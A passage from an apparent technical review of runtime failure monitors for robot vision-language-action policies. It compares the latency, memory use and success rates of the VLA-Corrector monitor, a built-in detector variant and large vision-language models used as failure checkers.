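|---|---|
| Preparing the image | 1.8 ms |
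| Vision encoder | 21.3 ms |
| Predicting the change | 2.8 ms |
| Comparing and checking the threshold | 0.9 ms |
| Whole monitor | 27.0 ms |
| Delay to the controller | 0.008 ms |
| Ordinary run of the policy | 232.5 ms |
| Run with correction | 243.2 ms |

The monitor barely delays the controller because it runs while the robot carries out movements that the policy has already computed. Most of the monitor's running time goes to the vision encoder, which has to run again because the policy doesn't process images that arrive between its own runs. The correction runs only after an alarm and adds 10.7 ms, or about 5%, to a run of the policy.

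The AgileX PiPER robot arm used in the real tests has 100 ms for each movement. The running times reported for it are identical to those from 500 images in a simulation, so the finding that none of 500 steps missed the deadline may come from comparing the simulation's timings with the arm's control period, without timing the arm separately. A computer four times slower than the A100 would need about 108 ms per image and would miss the deadline. Even on the A100, the 27 ms per image occupies the graphics card for 27% of each period, which would matter if the policy were computing its next chunk at the same time.

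The alarm takes longer, about 400 ms for five steps in a row. The corrected run of the policy takes another 243 ms, so a robot that waits for its new movements responds about 0.64 s after the drift becomes visible. Without a monitor, a robot with a 50-movement chunk could keep executing it for up to 5 s.

On the real arm, the success rate was 56% without the monitor and 73% with it, over 180 runs each. The gain was largest, from 40% to 68%, when someone moved the object or its target during the task. In simulation, π0.5 alone succeeded in 48.7% of runs, while the full system's success rate ranges from 54.3% to 64.4% across the paper's tables.

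*VLA-Corrector* evaluates the monitor mainly by these success rates and doesn't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. One experiment suggests the alarm alone contributes little. When the policy computed its next chunk while the robot was moving, replacing chunks at fixed intervals gave a success rate of 61.3%. Replacing them after an alarm, with a similar number of policy runs, gave 62.4%, a difference that could be chance. Adding the correction raised the rate to 67.1%, so the monitor was useful mainly because its error signal showed which way to correct the movements.

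The researchers also tried a built-in detector by training π0.5 itself to predict the change in image features as an additional task. They kept the correction. The success rate was 49.6%, barely above that of the unmonitored policy, compared with 64.4% for the separate monitor. They suspect that the additional task interfered with the features the policy needs for its movements. The success rate measures only the combined effect of detection and control, so it doesn't show which became worse. The result also isn't evidence against progress probes, which leave the policy unchanged.

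### A second large model as the monitor

The monitors that need the most computing time and memory are large models that watch the robot's camera images. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model with 8 billion parameters, the task instruction and recent frames, and asked it at each step whether the robot was failing. Each answer took 2.34 s on an A6000 graphics card, compared with about 1 ms for their own detector. A robot making ten movements per second would complete 23 of them before the answer arrived. At two bytes per parameter, the model would also need 16 GB of memory, more than twice as much as π0.5.

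It was also less accurate than the small detector, with a balanced accuracy of 71% compared with 84%. The test counted a run as failed if the model answered "yes" at any step, which makes false alarms likely in long runs. Requiring several "yes" answers in a row might have improved the accuracy but would have added seconds to the delay. Robometer, which has half as many parameters, takes 0.55 s per check.

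Some monitors run the policy several times and check whether its outputs agree. They need no second model, but they multiply the policy's computation. Seligmann and colleagues tested three such monitors, each using 32 samples, and found them too slow for real-time control.

Despite its delay, a large model can still be useful for catching failures that small detectors miss. If the robot smoothly puts the wrong object in the bowl, its movements and features may look normal, and recognising the mistake requires comparing the scene with the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding such a model to their two detectors. It could check the scene every few seconds while a small detector runs at every step, though the robot would need a much larger computer to hold both it and the policy.
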